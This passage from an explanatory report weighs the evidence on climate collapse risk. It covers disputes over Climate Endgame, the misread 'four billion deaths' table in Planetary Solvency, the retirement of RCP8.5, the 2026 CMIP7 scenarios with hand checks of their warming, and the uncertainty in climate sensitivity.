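|---|---|---|
| 2041–2060 | 2.0 °C (1.6–2.5) | 2.1 °C (1.7–2.6) |
| 2081–2100 | 2.7 °C (2.1–3.5) | 3.6 °C (2.8–4.6) |

The two paths hardly differ until the middle of the century. After that, warming is slower under SSP2-4.5, and by about 2090 it nearly reaches the level that Kemp and colleagues mapped for 2070. Local temperatures roughly follow the global average, so much the same places would become extremely hot, about twenty years later.

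The number of people exposed is less certain. The high-growth scenario has more than 12 billion people by 2100, while the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The number in the hot zone is therefore likely to be lower, but probably still many hundreds of millions, because the zone includes parts of India and West Africa.

People can survive such heat, as those in the rich Gulf states do with air conditioning, desalinated water and imported food. Kemp and colleagues worry more about the overlap between the hot zone and today's unstable states. The zone would also affect two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, according to *Climate change (2022)*, a University of Cambridge press release. Their map of "fragile heat" uses a 2021 index of political stability, which they call a rough proxy. A country's stability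 can change completely in fifty years, so the map is better at showing where trouble would matter than at predicting where it will occur.

### Do scientists already study the worst cases enough?

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophe but denied that the field neglects it. They found that RCP8.5 and its successor made up about half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. They also called SSP3-7.0 implausible because it assumes a coal-heavy world with no climate policy.

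Some researchers consider SSP2-4.5 a more plausible high-end emissions path and cite economic losses on that path of about 2 to 15% of world output in 2100. Average incomes would still more than double in most countries, even in a pessimistic future.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, accepted that emissions as high as SSP3-7.0 appear unlikely. They argued that temperatures could still reach similar levels if the climate responds more strongly than expected or emissions continue for longer. They also objected that counting high-emissions scenarios does not measure research on catastrophe, because these scenarios describe emissions, not what happens to societies.

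The two sides were partly measuring different things. Under RCP8.5's successor, warming reaches about 2.4 °C around 2050. Burgess and colleagues would count a study of crops in that year as high-emissions research, but it would not cover the effects of 4 °C of warming, let alone state failure. Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading who did not work on *Climate Endgame*, made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022). He thought there were more high-emissions studies than Kemp's team recognised, but agreed that they mostly covered direct effects rather than cascading ones.

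The 2026 scenarios confirm that Burgess and colleagues were right about emissions. Kemp and colleagues were right that research on high emissions cannot replace research on collapse, but they contributed to the confusion by illustrating an argument about fragile societies at modest warming with a map based on high emissions. The critics' estimate of economic losses does not settle whether collapse is possible at moderate warming, because it provides little information about breakdowns that would stop the economy from working normally.

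### The "5% chance" of catastrophe

In the same reply, Kemp and colleagues list five places where things could go wrong: emissions, the climate's response, the damage, the fragility of societies, and the way people react. If each has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, they write, the chance of catastrophe somewhere along the chain is still 5%:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

This calculation illustrates how small risks add up and is not an estimate of the risk of collapse. The 99% is an assumption, and at 99.9% the result would be 0.5%.

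The sum also relies on the assumption that a disaster at any one stage is enough for a global catastrophe. Optimists tend to assume instead that every stage has to go badly, which would happen only once in 10 billion cases if each of five independent stages had a 1% chance of doing so. Neither assumption is realistic. High emissions do no great harm if the climate barely responds, but a bad result at one stage can offset a mild one at another. For example, high climate sensitivity can turn moderate emissions into severe warming.

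### Does studying catastrophe do harm?

Burgess and colleagues warned that fear of catastrophe has led to terrible policies. Predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Kemp and colleagues answered that research on nuclear winter had helped campaigners for disarmament. Both accounts are accurate, so the effect of such research seems to depend on who uses it and whether the public can challenge those people.

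Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, feared that the research agenda could discourage action by making climate change look unsolvable. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, saw no conflict between democratic climate action and the study of extreme risks. The disaster researcher Ilan Kelman pointed to decades of earlier work on disasters and criticised Kemp, Xu and colleagues for using ideas such as tipping points uncritically. In *Reply to Kelman* (2022), they acknowledged the earlier work but noted that little of it considers human extinction. These objections don't bear on how likely collapse is.

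### Local collapse, a broken world and global collapse

Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, describe how a breakdown might unfold over a century or more. They define collapse as the loss of a society's capacity to provide security, the rule of law, and necessities such as food and water. In Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, the same three philosophers connect each stage to a level of warming:

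| Stage | What it looks like | Warming at which they think it a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Local collapse | Vulnerable places fail while the rest of the world mostly adapts | Above about 2 °C |
| Broken world | Many states and cities fail, and the survivors are short of food and water | Above about 3 °C |
| Global collapse | People abandon nearly all large cities, and no working states remain | About 4 °C |

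Those who argue that collapse remains possible give no probabilities. Their case for global collapse this century relied on the emissions scenario SSP3-7.0 and a still higher one, so it is weaker now that scientists expect lower emissions. Global collapse remains possible on their argument because warming could exceed 4 °C under the highest of the 2026 scenarios, though the 4 °C threshold comes mostly from expert opinion. The case for local collapse has weakened least, because low-lying atolls could become uninhabitable on the path expected today.

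Steel and colleagues group the possible causes of collapse into three types. Direct impacts, such as heat and rising seas, could ruin farming or water supplies. Social feedbacks could worsen the damage, as when food shortages cause political conflict that stops a government from adapting. Climate change could also weaken societies until an unrelated shock, such as a pandemic, causes them to collapse.

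Historians have found that climate alone rarely destroyed past societies, which usually faced several pressures together. Steel and colleagues see this as a warning that societies could fail under climate damage they might otherwise have managed. It also gives grounds for hope, because better government could prevent a collapse even if the temperature keeps rising. They want researchers to study failures and also successes, such as cities on sinking land whose people built sea defences instead of leaving.

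They also criticise other writers on collapse for ignoring the falling cost of wind and solar power. Like Jaccard, they doubt that markets alone will complete the shift away from fossil fuels. They add that low-emissions scenarios rely on large amounts of carbon removal, which may prove impossible or too expensive.

### The actuaries and the four billion deaths

Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025) apply insurance methods to the whole planet in *Planetary Solvency*, a report from the University of Exeter and Britain's professional body for actuaries, who calculate financial risks. An insurer is solvent if it can pay its customers. By analogy, Trust and colleagues ask whether nature can keep supplying the food, water and stable climate people depend on.

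European insurers must hold enough capital to keep their chance of failing in any year below 0.5%. A commonly used limit on future carbon emissions gives only an even chance of holding warming well below 2 °C. Trust and colleagues find it strange to accept so much more risk for the planet than for an insurance company. The comparison is incomplete, because missing a temperature target is not the same as going bankrupt, and nobody knows how likely collapse would be if the target were missed.

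The report became famous for a table in its appendix. The row labelled "extreme" lists warming of 3 °C or more by 2050, a loss of at least half of world output, and more than four billion deaths. Campaigners including Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, took this as a prediction that 3 °C would kill four billion people, and Hallam helped start a campaign called 4 Billion Dead.

A clarification on the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Planetary Solvency* web page explains that each column in the report's table is a separate scale of severity, so a row is not a prediction that its entries will occur together. The climate scientist David Armstrong McKay spoke to one of the report's authors for climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026) and found that the death figures were not based on scientific analysis. The report leaves deaths out of its assessment because there was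 too little research. Campaigners combined entries from the same row, and so did the University of Exeter's *Risk-informed policies needed to avoid climate meltdown*, which warned of 2 °C by 2050 with a possible 25% loss of world output. Both figures come from the row labelled "catastrophic".

In *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?*, Spratt (2026) rejects that death toll even though he is deeply alarmed about climate change. He expects warming to take fifty years to reach 3 °C, and four billion deaths over that period would average 80 million a year, more than now die from all causes. He suspects that somebody copied the percentages for economic loss into the column for deaths. A given percentage loss in output does not imply the same percentage of deaths. American output fell by about 30% in the Great Depression, and death rates did not rise.

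Trust and colleagues present the loss of half of world output between 2070 and 2090 as a finding, but it comes from a reverse stress test, in which analysts start with a disastrous loss and look for what could cause it. Spratt notes that the same curves give losses of 30 to 80%, depending on the temperature at which the modeller assumes the economy is worth nothing. The method is useful for finding weaknesses, but it cannot show that the loss will happen.

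Trust and colleagues' criticism of low estimates is stronger. One widely used estimate puts the cost of 3 °C at about 2% of output, partly by assuming that warming barely affects sectors that make up 87% of the economy. Published estimates for 3 °C mostly range from 2% to 44%. Trust and colleagues would plan for the highest until evidence shows it to be too high, which is sensible for an insurer but a poor way to make a forecast.

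The report also isn't independent support for *Climate Endgame*. It adapts its severity scale from that article, Timothy Lenton of Exeter co-wrote both, and Kemp served on the report's advisory group.

### What cheap clean energy might not fix

These writers give three main reasons to doubt that technology will prevent collapse: societies depend on one another and on nature, wealth is very unequal, and shocks can move faster than solutions.

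Desalination can replace some rainfall and fertiliser can replace some natural fertility, so Trust and colleagues go too far when they write that the services nature provides "cannot be replaced by technology when they are gone". But nobody could desalinate enough water to replace a monsoon for hundreds of millions of farmers. Societies also depend on trade with one another, which usually protects them from local harvest failures, but governments may restrict it just when several harvests fail together.

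Inequality matters because the countries most exposed to heat often have the least money and the weakest governments. Solar panels are cheap, but Steel and colleagues point out that buyers in poor countries still struggle to get loans for them. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse over some five thousand years, Kemp argues that societies in which a small elite takes most of the wealth become corrupt and brittle, so that droughts, diseases or invasions they might once have survived can destroy them.

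Kemp thinks a modern collapse would be worse than earlier ones. When an empire fell, many farmers could go back to growing their own food, but most people today cannot, and some governments now have nuclear weapons. The world also shares one economy and is warming faster than it did for earlier societies. On this view, technology that makes the world richer without making it more equal could leave it just as fragile. However, inequality is only one influence on stability, and many very unequal societies have lasted for centuries.

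Technology has a better record against sudden disasters than these arguments suggest. The Breakthrough Institute reports that the share of people killed by extreme weather has fallen at least 25-fold over roughly a century, despite the warming. Forecasts, warnings and sturdier buildings account for much of the decline. However, the figure covers only direct deaths, not deaths from the wars or famines that a cascade might cause.

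Trust and colleagues worry about speed for another reason, which they call derailment risk. Governments that face one emergency after another may have no money or attention left for cutting emissions, which would lead to more warming and more emergencies. Cheap solar power weakens this argument, because a government short of money has good reason to buy the cheapest electricity. But crises also tend to make loans more expensive, and that hurts solar farms more than gas plants because more of a solar farm's cost comes upfront.

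## How much of the fall in expected warming is due to technology

Clean technology accounts for much less than the whole difference in warming between the retired highest emissions scenario and the new scenario for current policies. The planet would warm by about 4.7 °C by 2100 under the old scenario and 2.9 °C under the new one, a difference larger than the warming people have caused since 1850. Optimists often cite the old scenario's retirement as evidence that clean technology has already averted extreme warming, but that scenario was never a likely outcome, and governments deserve part of the credit for what did change.

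### How a worst case became "business as usual"

In 2011 several modelling teams published four Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs, so that climate scientists could run their models on the same inputs. Each was numbered by the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 was the highest. In that scenario, the population grows to about 12 billion, technology improves slowly, coal use rises about fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. When oil runs short, companies turn coal into fuel for cars.

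*On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, notes that RCP8.5 did not seem far-fetched when it was designed. Global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive and hardly anyone drove an electric car. But the designers meant RCP8.5 as a worst case, with higher emissions than about 90% of the available baseline scenarios, which assume no further effort to limit climate change. Some baselines had carbon dioxide emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, which scientists often presented as a success for climate policy.

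Researchers build scenarios to explore possibilities, and several teams may share the same mistaken assumption, so a scenario's percentile within a collection is not its probability. Even so, nothing in the original work suggested that RCP8.5 was the most likely future.

Many scientists and journalists nevertheless came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four pathways without a target for limiting climate change, so it was the obvious choice for comparing a world that acts on climate change with one that doesn't. And its strong warming stands out from natural variations in the weather, which makes the results easier to analyse.

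### The argument over coal

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi published the most influential criticism of RCP8.5 in 2017. They questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it and explained why so many scenarios returned to coal. Modellers had assumed that companies would eventually learn to mine most of the mapped coal cheaply, so coal was the cheapest replacement when oil and gas ran down in the models. Halstead's doubts about deep, thin seams rest on reasoning similar to Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's.

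Ritchie and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather argued in 2019 that about 3 °C of warming had become the business-as-usual outcome. In 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely one. They thought it was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year in *PNAS*. They found that its total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real total, and that it best matched expected emissions up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that RCP8.5 already included too much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and that the totals matched largely because it included too little from cleared land.

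Defenders of RCP8.5 reasonably argued that it was useful for near-term planning. Warming up to about 2050 depends fairly little on the scenario, so an engineer designing a drain to last thirty years could use RCP8.5 without going far wrong. But its accuracy over the first fifteen years is almost no evidence about 2100, because scenarios start from the same present and take decades to diverge. RCP8.5 was extreme because it assumed people would burn so much coal after 2050.

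### The decision in 2026

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, April 2026) sets out seven replacement scenarios for CMIP7, the seventh round of a project in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. The paper calls the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions.

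Van Vuuren and colleagues don't say how much each of the three reasons counts. Technology is only one of them, and the emissions trend is partly a result of the other two. They treat plausibility as a subjective judgment that a scenario has a non-negligible chance of happening. They give no probabilities, and they accept that the real future could fall outside their range.

The scenario designers made the decision, not the IPCC. President Trump presented it as an admission by the United Nations' top climate committee that its projections had been wrong, but McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, call his claims about the IPCC false. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on a blog run by climate scientists, describes the change as a normal update for a new round of modelling.

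It was still an unusual update. The highest scenarios in the three previous rounds all led to between 4.6 and 4.9 °C by 2100, and this is the first time in four rounds that the top has come down. The modellers published the emissions data on 1 September 2026. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, which makes them directly comparable:

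| Scenario | What happens to emissions | Total carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100, climate model (°C) | Warming by 2100, straight-line formula (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | Coal use soars | 7,600 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| SSP3-7.0 (old) | Coal-heavy world without climate policy | 5,140 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| High | Governments roll back policies | 3,820 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| High-to-low | Same until mid-century, then net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
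| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Medium-low | Deep cuts after 2040 | 1,757 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Low-to-negative | Late cuts, then very large removals | 384 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Very low | The fastest cuts that seem plausible | 310 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The last column is a check by hand. It starts from the 1.37 °C of human-caused warming that Forster and colleagues estimate for 2025 and adds 0.45 °C for every trillion tonnes of CO₂ emitted after that. Emissions after 2025 are each scenario's total minus the roughly 85 billion tonnes emitted in 2024 and 2025. For the Medium scenario, they come to 2.73 trillion tonnes, which gives 1.37 + 0.45 × 2.73 ≈ 2.6 °C.

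For the new scenarios, the formula gives 0.1 to 0.3 °C less warming than the climate model, roughly as expected, since it leaves out methane, other gases and the loss of cooling from aerosols. It matches the model almost exactly for SSP5-8.5, even though that scenario also has high methane emissions, probably because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds slightly less warming when total emissions are very large.

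The check confirms that the lower warming comes from lower emissions, not from a changed estimate of how the climate responds to them. The High scenario has about 3,800 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide than SSP5-8.5. The formula gives 1.7 °C less warming for that reduction, more than the 1.4 °C difference given by the climate model.

### What slower growth in emissions implies

A comparison with past growth rates shows why the old scenario lost credibility. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 2006 to 2015 but only 0.3% a year from 2016 to 2025. Suppose that emissions start from about 42.5 billion tonnes in 2024 and change at a constant rate until 2100:

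| Yearly change | Total, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| +1.7% | 6,700 | SSP5-8.5 |
| +0.3% | 3,700 | High |
| 0% | 3,300 | Between High and Medium |
| −0.3% | 2,900 | Medium |

SSP5-8.5 looks like an extension of the 2000s coal boom, and the High scenario like an extension of the past ten years. In the Medium scenario, emissions start falling soon and keep falling, but actual emissions have not yet clearly begun to fall. So although this scenario holds policies constant, it assumes that clean technology will keep replacing fossil fuels.

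Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that the Medium scenario is a benchmark and not the most likely future. Its projected warming of 2.9 °C is slightly above the current-policy estimates from Climate Action Tracker (2.7 °C) and the IEA (at least 2.4 °C). That projection could be too high if the models behind it underestimate solar power, as earlier models did, or too low if more governments weaken their policies.

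### How much of the difference is real progress

Nobody can know how much the world would have warmed if clean energy had stayed expensive. Hausfather and colleagues estimate it using the average of the baseline scenarios collected for the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions, which leads to about 3.5 °C by 2100. A preliminary version of the Medium scenario leads to 2.8 °C. By this estimate, 0.7 °C of the total difference of about 1.7 °C is progress, and the other 1.0 °C was never likely to happen.

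The final Medium scenario gives 2.9 °C, which lowers the estimate of progress to about 0.6 °C. Other projections suggest slightly more progress. Before the Paris Agreement, the IEA expected 3.5 °C of warming and Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6 °C. Climate Action Tracker now expects 2.7 °C, 0.9 °C lower than before.

The starting point of 3.5 °C may be too low because modellers had already built some of the fall in clean energy costs into the baselines in the IPCC's collection. It may instead be too high if the baselines assumed that the world would return to coal, as Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's work suggests many did. In that case, some of the 0.6 °C also comes from correcting that mistake.

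An estimate of 0.6 to 0.9 °C is therefore reasonable but rough. Optimists often claim more. Halstead wrote that current policy once seemed to imply about 4 °C, and Hausfather himself used that figure in his response to Gates's memo. Measured from 4 °C, the improvement is more than a degree. Even 0.6 °C is a large change. By the formula, it is the warming caused by more than 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 30 years of emissions at today's rate.

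### Why technology and policy are hard to separate

Hausfather and colleagues do not estimate how much of the progress is due to technology and how much to policy. They think projected emissions would probably have fallen even without the Paris Agreement, because clean energy would have kept getting cheaper. But they stress that governments helped make it cheaper. If German subsidies in 2004 led to cheap solar panels in Pakistan in 2024, the emissions those panels avoided could be credited to both technology and policy.

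The two also reinforce each other. A carbon price closes more coal plants when solar power is a cheap alternative, and cheap solar replaces more coal where a government has built the power lines. An example with invented numbers shows what this does to any attempt to share out the credit:

| World | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Expensive clean technology, no climate policy | 3.5 °C |
| Cheap clean technology, no climate policy | 3.2 °C |
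| Expensive clean technology, climate policy | 3.3 °C |
| Cheap clean technology, climate policy | 2.9 °C |

Technology and policy together prevent 0.6 °C in this example. Technology accounts for 0.3 °C, or half, if it is counted first, and 0.4 °C, or two thirds, if it is counted after policy. Neither answer is more correct. Real numbers would be even harder to interpret, because the world in the second row would need cheap solar panels that no government had paid to develop.

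Some of the improvement may have little to do with either cause. Ritchie and Hausfather pointed out in 2019 that the rapid growth in coal use during the 2000s did not necessarily reflect longer-term trends. China was building cities, steelworks and power plants very quickly, and that growth was bound to slow. Projections made at the height of the boom would have fallen later even if solar panels had stayed expensive.

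Recent projections are also evidence that technology does not explain all of the fall in expected warming. Climate Action Tracker's projection fell by about 1 °C between 2015 and 2021, then stalled even as solar panels and batteries became much cheaper. Forecasters may have already accounted for the lower prices, but the stall suggests that falling prices do not automatically lower expected warming.

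For judging the risk of collapse, it may be more useful to ask how much of the progress would survive if governments stopped trying to limit warming. The High scenario from Van Vuuren and colleagues gives a rough answer. It assumes that climate policy is rolled back, interest in fossil fuels grows and clean technology develops little further. Warming in this scenario reaches 3.3 °C, which is still 0.2 °C below the average of the old baselines. On that comparison, about a third of the 0.6 °C fall is secure, and the rest depends on policies and progress continuing.

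That probably understates how much is secure, because it compares an extreme scenario with an average one. A milder rollback would leave emissions lower than in the High scenario. Experience since 2025 supports this, as Climate Action Tracker estimates that dropping the American pledge and net zero target adds less than 0.1 °C. Solar farms and electric cars that people have already bought continue to run after a subsidy ends, and factories can still make cheap panels.

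### Is the High scenario still too high?

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who co-wrote the critique of *Climate Endgame* with Burgess and Ritchie, welcomed the retirement of the old scenarios but doubts the new High one. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026), he complains that the scenario's designers asked for emissions "as high as plausible" without publishing a formal analysis of what is plausible.

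Pielke accepts the High scenario's use of coal, which reaches 1.5 times the 2025 level by 2100 and keeps roughly today's share of the energy supply. "Extreme? Yes. Likely? No. Plausible? Yes," he writes. He objects to the scenario's assumption about carbon intensity, the carbon released per unit of energy used. Carbon intensity has fallen by about 0.4% a year since 1900, mostly before any government had a climate policy. In the High scenario it keeps falling at that rate until 2050 and then stops falling. Pielke calls this "technological regression", a phrase he borrows from Jesse Ausubel, who criticised an IPCC scenario on the same grounds in the 1990s.

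The assumption is pessimistic, but it makes little difference to warming. If carbon intensity followed the long-run trend to 2100, it would end up 21% lower than in the High scenario. With the same energy use, emissions in 2100 would be about 43 billion tonnes instead of 55. If this gap grew steadily from zero in 2050, it would add up to roughly 300 billion tonnes by 2100, or 0.13 °C of warming under the formula. The High scenario would then lead to about 3.2 °C instead of 3.3 °C.

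Pielke's figures also show that the decline in carbon intensity slowed from 0.4% a year between 1900 and 1990 to 0.2% a year between 1990 and 2024, a period that includes China's coal boom. At the slower rate, carbon intensity in 2100 would be only about 7% lower than in the High scenario. The decline has sped up again, reaching 0.9% in 2025, so a complete halt after 2050 remains unlikely. However, the designers wanted the High scenario to represent the edge of what is plausible, and they expected people to judge it less likely than the middle scenarios.

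Van Vuuren and colleagues also describe how progress could stall. Nationalism and regional conflict could lead governments to restrict trade, and the metals for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries could become scarce or hard to import. People might oppose new wind farms, or fear for jobs in mining and drilling. American tariffs have already raised the price of imported solar modules, so such a stall could plausibly begin, but these obstacles seem less likely to last for fifty years across the whole world.

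The High scenario is also open to question because it uses considerably more fossil fuel than today's known reserves, meaning deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology. Its fuel use stays well within total resources, which include undiscovered and more expensive deposits, but extracting that much would require better technology or higher prices. RCP8.5 has a more severe version of this problem with coal.

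The designers also asked modellers to leave the effects of climate change on society out of all seven scenarios, because other researchers will use the results to estimate those effects and would otherwise count them twice. The economy in the High scenario therefore behaves as if 3.3 °C of warming did no damage, although severe damage might reduce emissions by shrinking the economy or persuading governments to act. For the same reason, none of the seven scenarios could show a collapse, however likely one might be.

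*The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) found that projected fossil emissions up to 2100 fell by 21% in the High scenario and 18% in the Medium one between April and July 2026, as model results replaced placeholder figures. The warming estimates barely moved, probably because changes in other gases, land use or the climate model's inputs offset the cut. Fossil carbon dioxide alone can therefore be a misleading measure of how much the outlook has improved.

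Pielke would use the Medium-low to Medium range, which he puts at 2.3 to 3.0 °C, as the reference for research. *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (Pielke, 2026) selects scenarios that fit recent emissions and near-term energy forecasts. None has a central estimate above 3 °C. The median is 2.1 °C, well below Climate Action Tracker's 2.7 °C, probably because many scenarios that match today's trends include strong climate policies later in the century. His selection is useful for ruling out high emissions, but the 2.1 °C should not be read as a forecast of warming under current policies.

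Pielke is also suspicious of how others will use the High scenario. In September 2026, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in *The New York Times* that the new projections were "pretty alarming". Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, replied that this brought RCP8.5 back under another name. He is right that the scenarios are not forecasts, and confusing the two is how RCP8.5 came to be treated as "business as usual". But Hausfather's concern is also fair, because a strong climate response or continued emissions after 2100 could still cause very high warming without the old coal assumptions.

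### Emissions above every new scenario

Ryan Katz-Rosene, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, raised the opposite challenge in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2 December 2026). One of the Global Carbon Project charts he annotates shows emissions above all the main new scenarios, including High. He finds this awkward because the designers introduced the new scenarios partly because the old high ones had become implausible. He adds that the margins are "razor thin", and that emissions are about as close to the Low-to-negative scenario as to the High one.

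Judging by the Global Carbon Project's numbers, the gap between measured emissions and the scenarios seems to mean very little. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) puts total emissions for 2025 at 42.8 billion tonnes, give or take 3.2 billion. The scenarios share measured data only up to 2023, and their values for 2024 and 2025 come from models. Carbon Brief reports that the Global Carbon Project has since raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because new research suggests that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought. A revision like that could put measured emissions above the scenarios without any rise in actual emissions. The jump in land-use emissions during the El Niño, mostly from fires and damaged forests, also added about 0.7 billion tonnes to the 2026 total.

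Even if emissions stayed 0.3 billion tonnes a year above the High scenario until 2100, the extra would total only about 22 billion tonnes, which would add about 0.01 °C of warming. Schwalm and colleagues inferred too much from the close match between RCP8.5 and emissions up to 2020, and treating the 2026 gap as evidence for the High scenario would repeat that mistake.

The scenarios will become easier to tell apart in the 2030s. If emissions rise by 0.3% a year, roughly as in the High scenario, they will reach about 44.6 billion tonnes in 2036. If they fall by 0.3% a year, close to the average rate in the Medium scenario, they will be about 42.0 billion tonnes. The difference of 2.6 billion tonnes is several times the effect of the 2026 fires.

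## How far warming could exceed the forecasts, and what technology could do about it

Even a perfect forecast of emissions would leave the temperature uncertain by well over a degree. In the Medium scenario, in which policies stay as they were in 2025, the central estimate for 2100 is 2.9 °C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.9 °C. In the High scenario, the range is 2.6 to 4.4 °C. Clean technology lowers emissions but cannot change how strongly the climate responds to them, so warming could exceed optimists' forecasts even if solar power grows as they expect.

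### Why one emissions path gives many temperatures

Hausfather calculated these ranges by running each scenario through 841 versions of a simple climate model called FaIR. The versions differ in how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide and how much of the gas the oceans and land absorb, but all fit the warming and ocean heating measured so far. He then left out the coolest 5% and the hottest 5% of the results.

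Part of the spread comes from carbon-cycle feedbacks. Oceans and land now take up more than half of each year's emissions, but warmer water holds less carbon dioxide, and drought, fire and thawing soil release carbon stored on land. Warming therefore leaves more of the gas in the air, which causes more warming. In earlier rounds of modelling, every climate model received the same carbon dioxide concentrations, which hid this uncertainty. Van Vuuren and colleagues now want most groups to start from emissions and calculate concentrations with their models, which they expect to widen the range of results.

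The models may still omit some feedbacks. According to a November 2026 news item from Woodwell Climate, an American research centre, these could add 20 to 30% to warming this century. If that applied to the 1.5 °C still to come in the Medium scenario, it would add 0.3 to 0.45 °C.

The rest of the spread comes mostly from climate sensitivity. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 extra watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface. The planet then warms until it sheds that much more heat to space. If λ is the extra heat it sheds for each degree of warming, then:

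climate sensitivity = 3.9 ÷ λ

| λ (watts per square metre per °C) | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.2 °C |
| 1.3 | 3.0 °C |
| 0.8 | 4.9 °C |

λ is uncertain mainly because nobody knows exactly how clouds will change. Starting from the middle row, an error of 0.5 in one direction lowers the sensitivity by 0.8 °C, while the same error in the other direction raises it by 1.9 °C. As a result, both scenarios' warming ranges extend further above their central estimates than below.

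The range within the Medium scenario spans 1.7 °C, while the central estimates for Medium and High differ by only 0.4 °C. The climate's response therefore affects the temperature in 2100 more than whether governments keep or repeal today's policies. Deep cuts in emissions make a much bigger difference. The top of the range in the Low scenario is 2.7 °C, so a world that cut emissions quickly but warmed more than expected would still probably be cooler than a world that kept today's policies and warmed as expected.

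### How scientists narrowed the range of climate sensitivity

Estimates of climate sensitivity barely improved for decades. A committee led by the American meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1979, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. In 2020 a team led by Steven Sherwood narrowed the likely range to 2.6 to 3.9 °C.

Sherwood's team combined evidence from studies of individual feedbacks such as clouds, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates, including the last ice age. Each alone allows a wide range of climate sensitivities, but their errors are largely independent, so values that fit all three are much more likely to be right. A sensitivity below 2 °C, for example, is hard to reconcile with any of them.

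Halstead rightly says that this narrowing makes very high warming less likely. But the bottom of the range rose by 1.1 °C while the top fell by only 0.6 °C, so the new evidence did more to rule out low warming than high warming. Several members of the team emphasised this in an article titled *Why low-end 'climate sensitivity' can now be ruled out* (Forster, Hausfather and colleagues, 2020).

### The dispute over faster warming

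From 1970 to the early 2010s, the planet warmed by a little under 0.2 °C per decade. Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, estimate that it has since warmed by about 0.35 °C per decade. They subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun from five temperature records, then tested whether the remaining data fit a constant rate of warming since 1970. They rejected a constant rate with more than 98% confidence in all five records. Without the subtraction, the same tests fall short of 95% confidence.

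The result therefore depends on how well El Niño's effect was removed, a step Hausfather considers "more of an art than a science". In *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026), he doubted that anyone could confidently choose 0.35 °C over the 0.27 °C in *Indicators of Global Climate Change*. In the same article, Claudie Beaulieu, who had found no detectable surge in a 2024 study, was reassured that all five records agreed but warned that the acceleration might be temporary. The climate scientist Michael Mann saw no acceleration over the past decade.

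Most of those who accept that warming has accelerated attribute much of the acceleration to cleaner air. Sulphur pollution forms aerosols that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, and the world's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by about 40% since 2000. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* that aerosols affect the climate far more than the IPCC estimates. In 2020 an international rule sharply cut the sulphur in ship fuel. Satellites show that the Earth now absorbs 1.7 watts per square metre more sunlight than in 2010, with a jump after 2020 over the North Pacific and North Atlantic, where ships were a major source of aerosols. Hansen's team attributes about 0.5 watts of this to the shipping rule, but five modelling studies put the rule's effect at only 0.07 to 0.15 watts.

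Their estimate matters because scientists partly infer climate sensitivity from past warming:

past warming ≈ responsiveness of the climate × (greenhouse heating − aerosol cooling)

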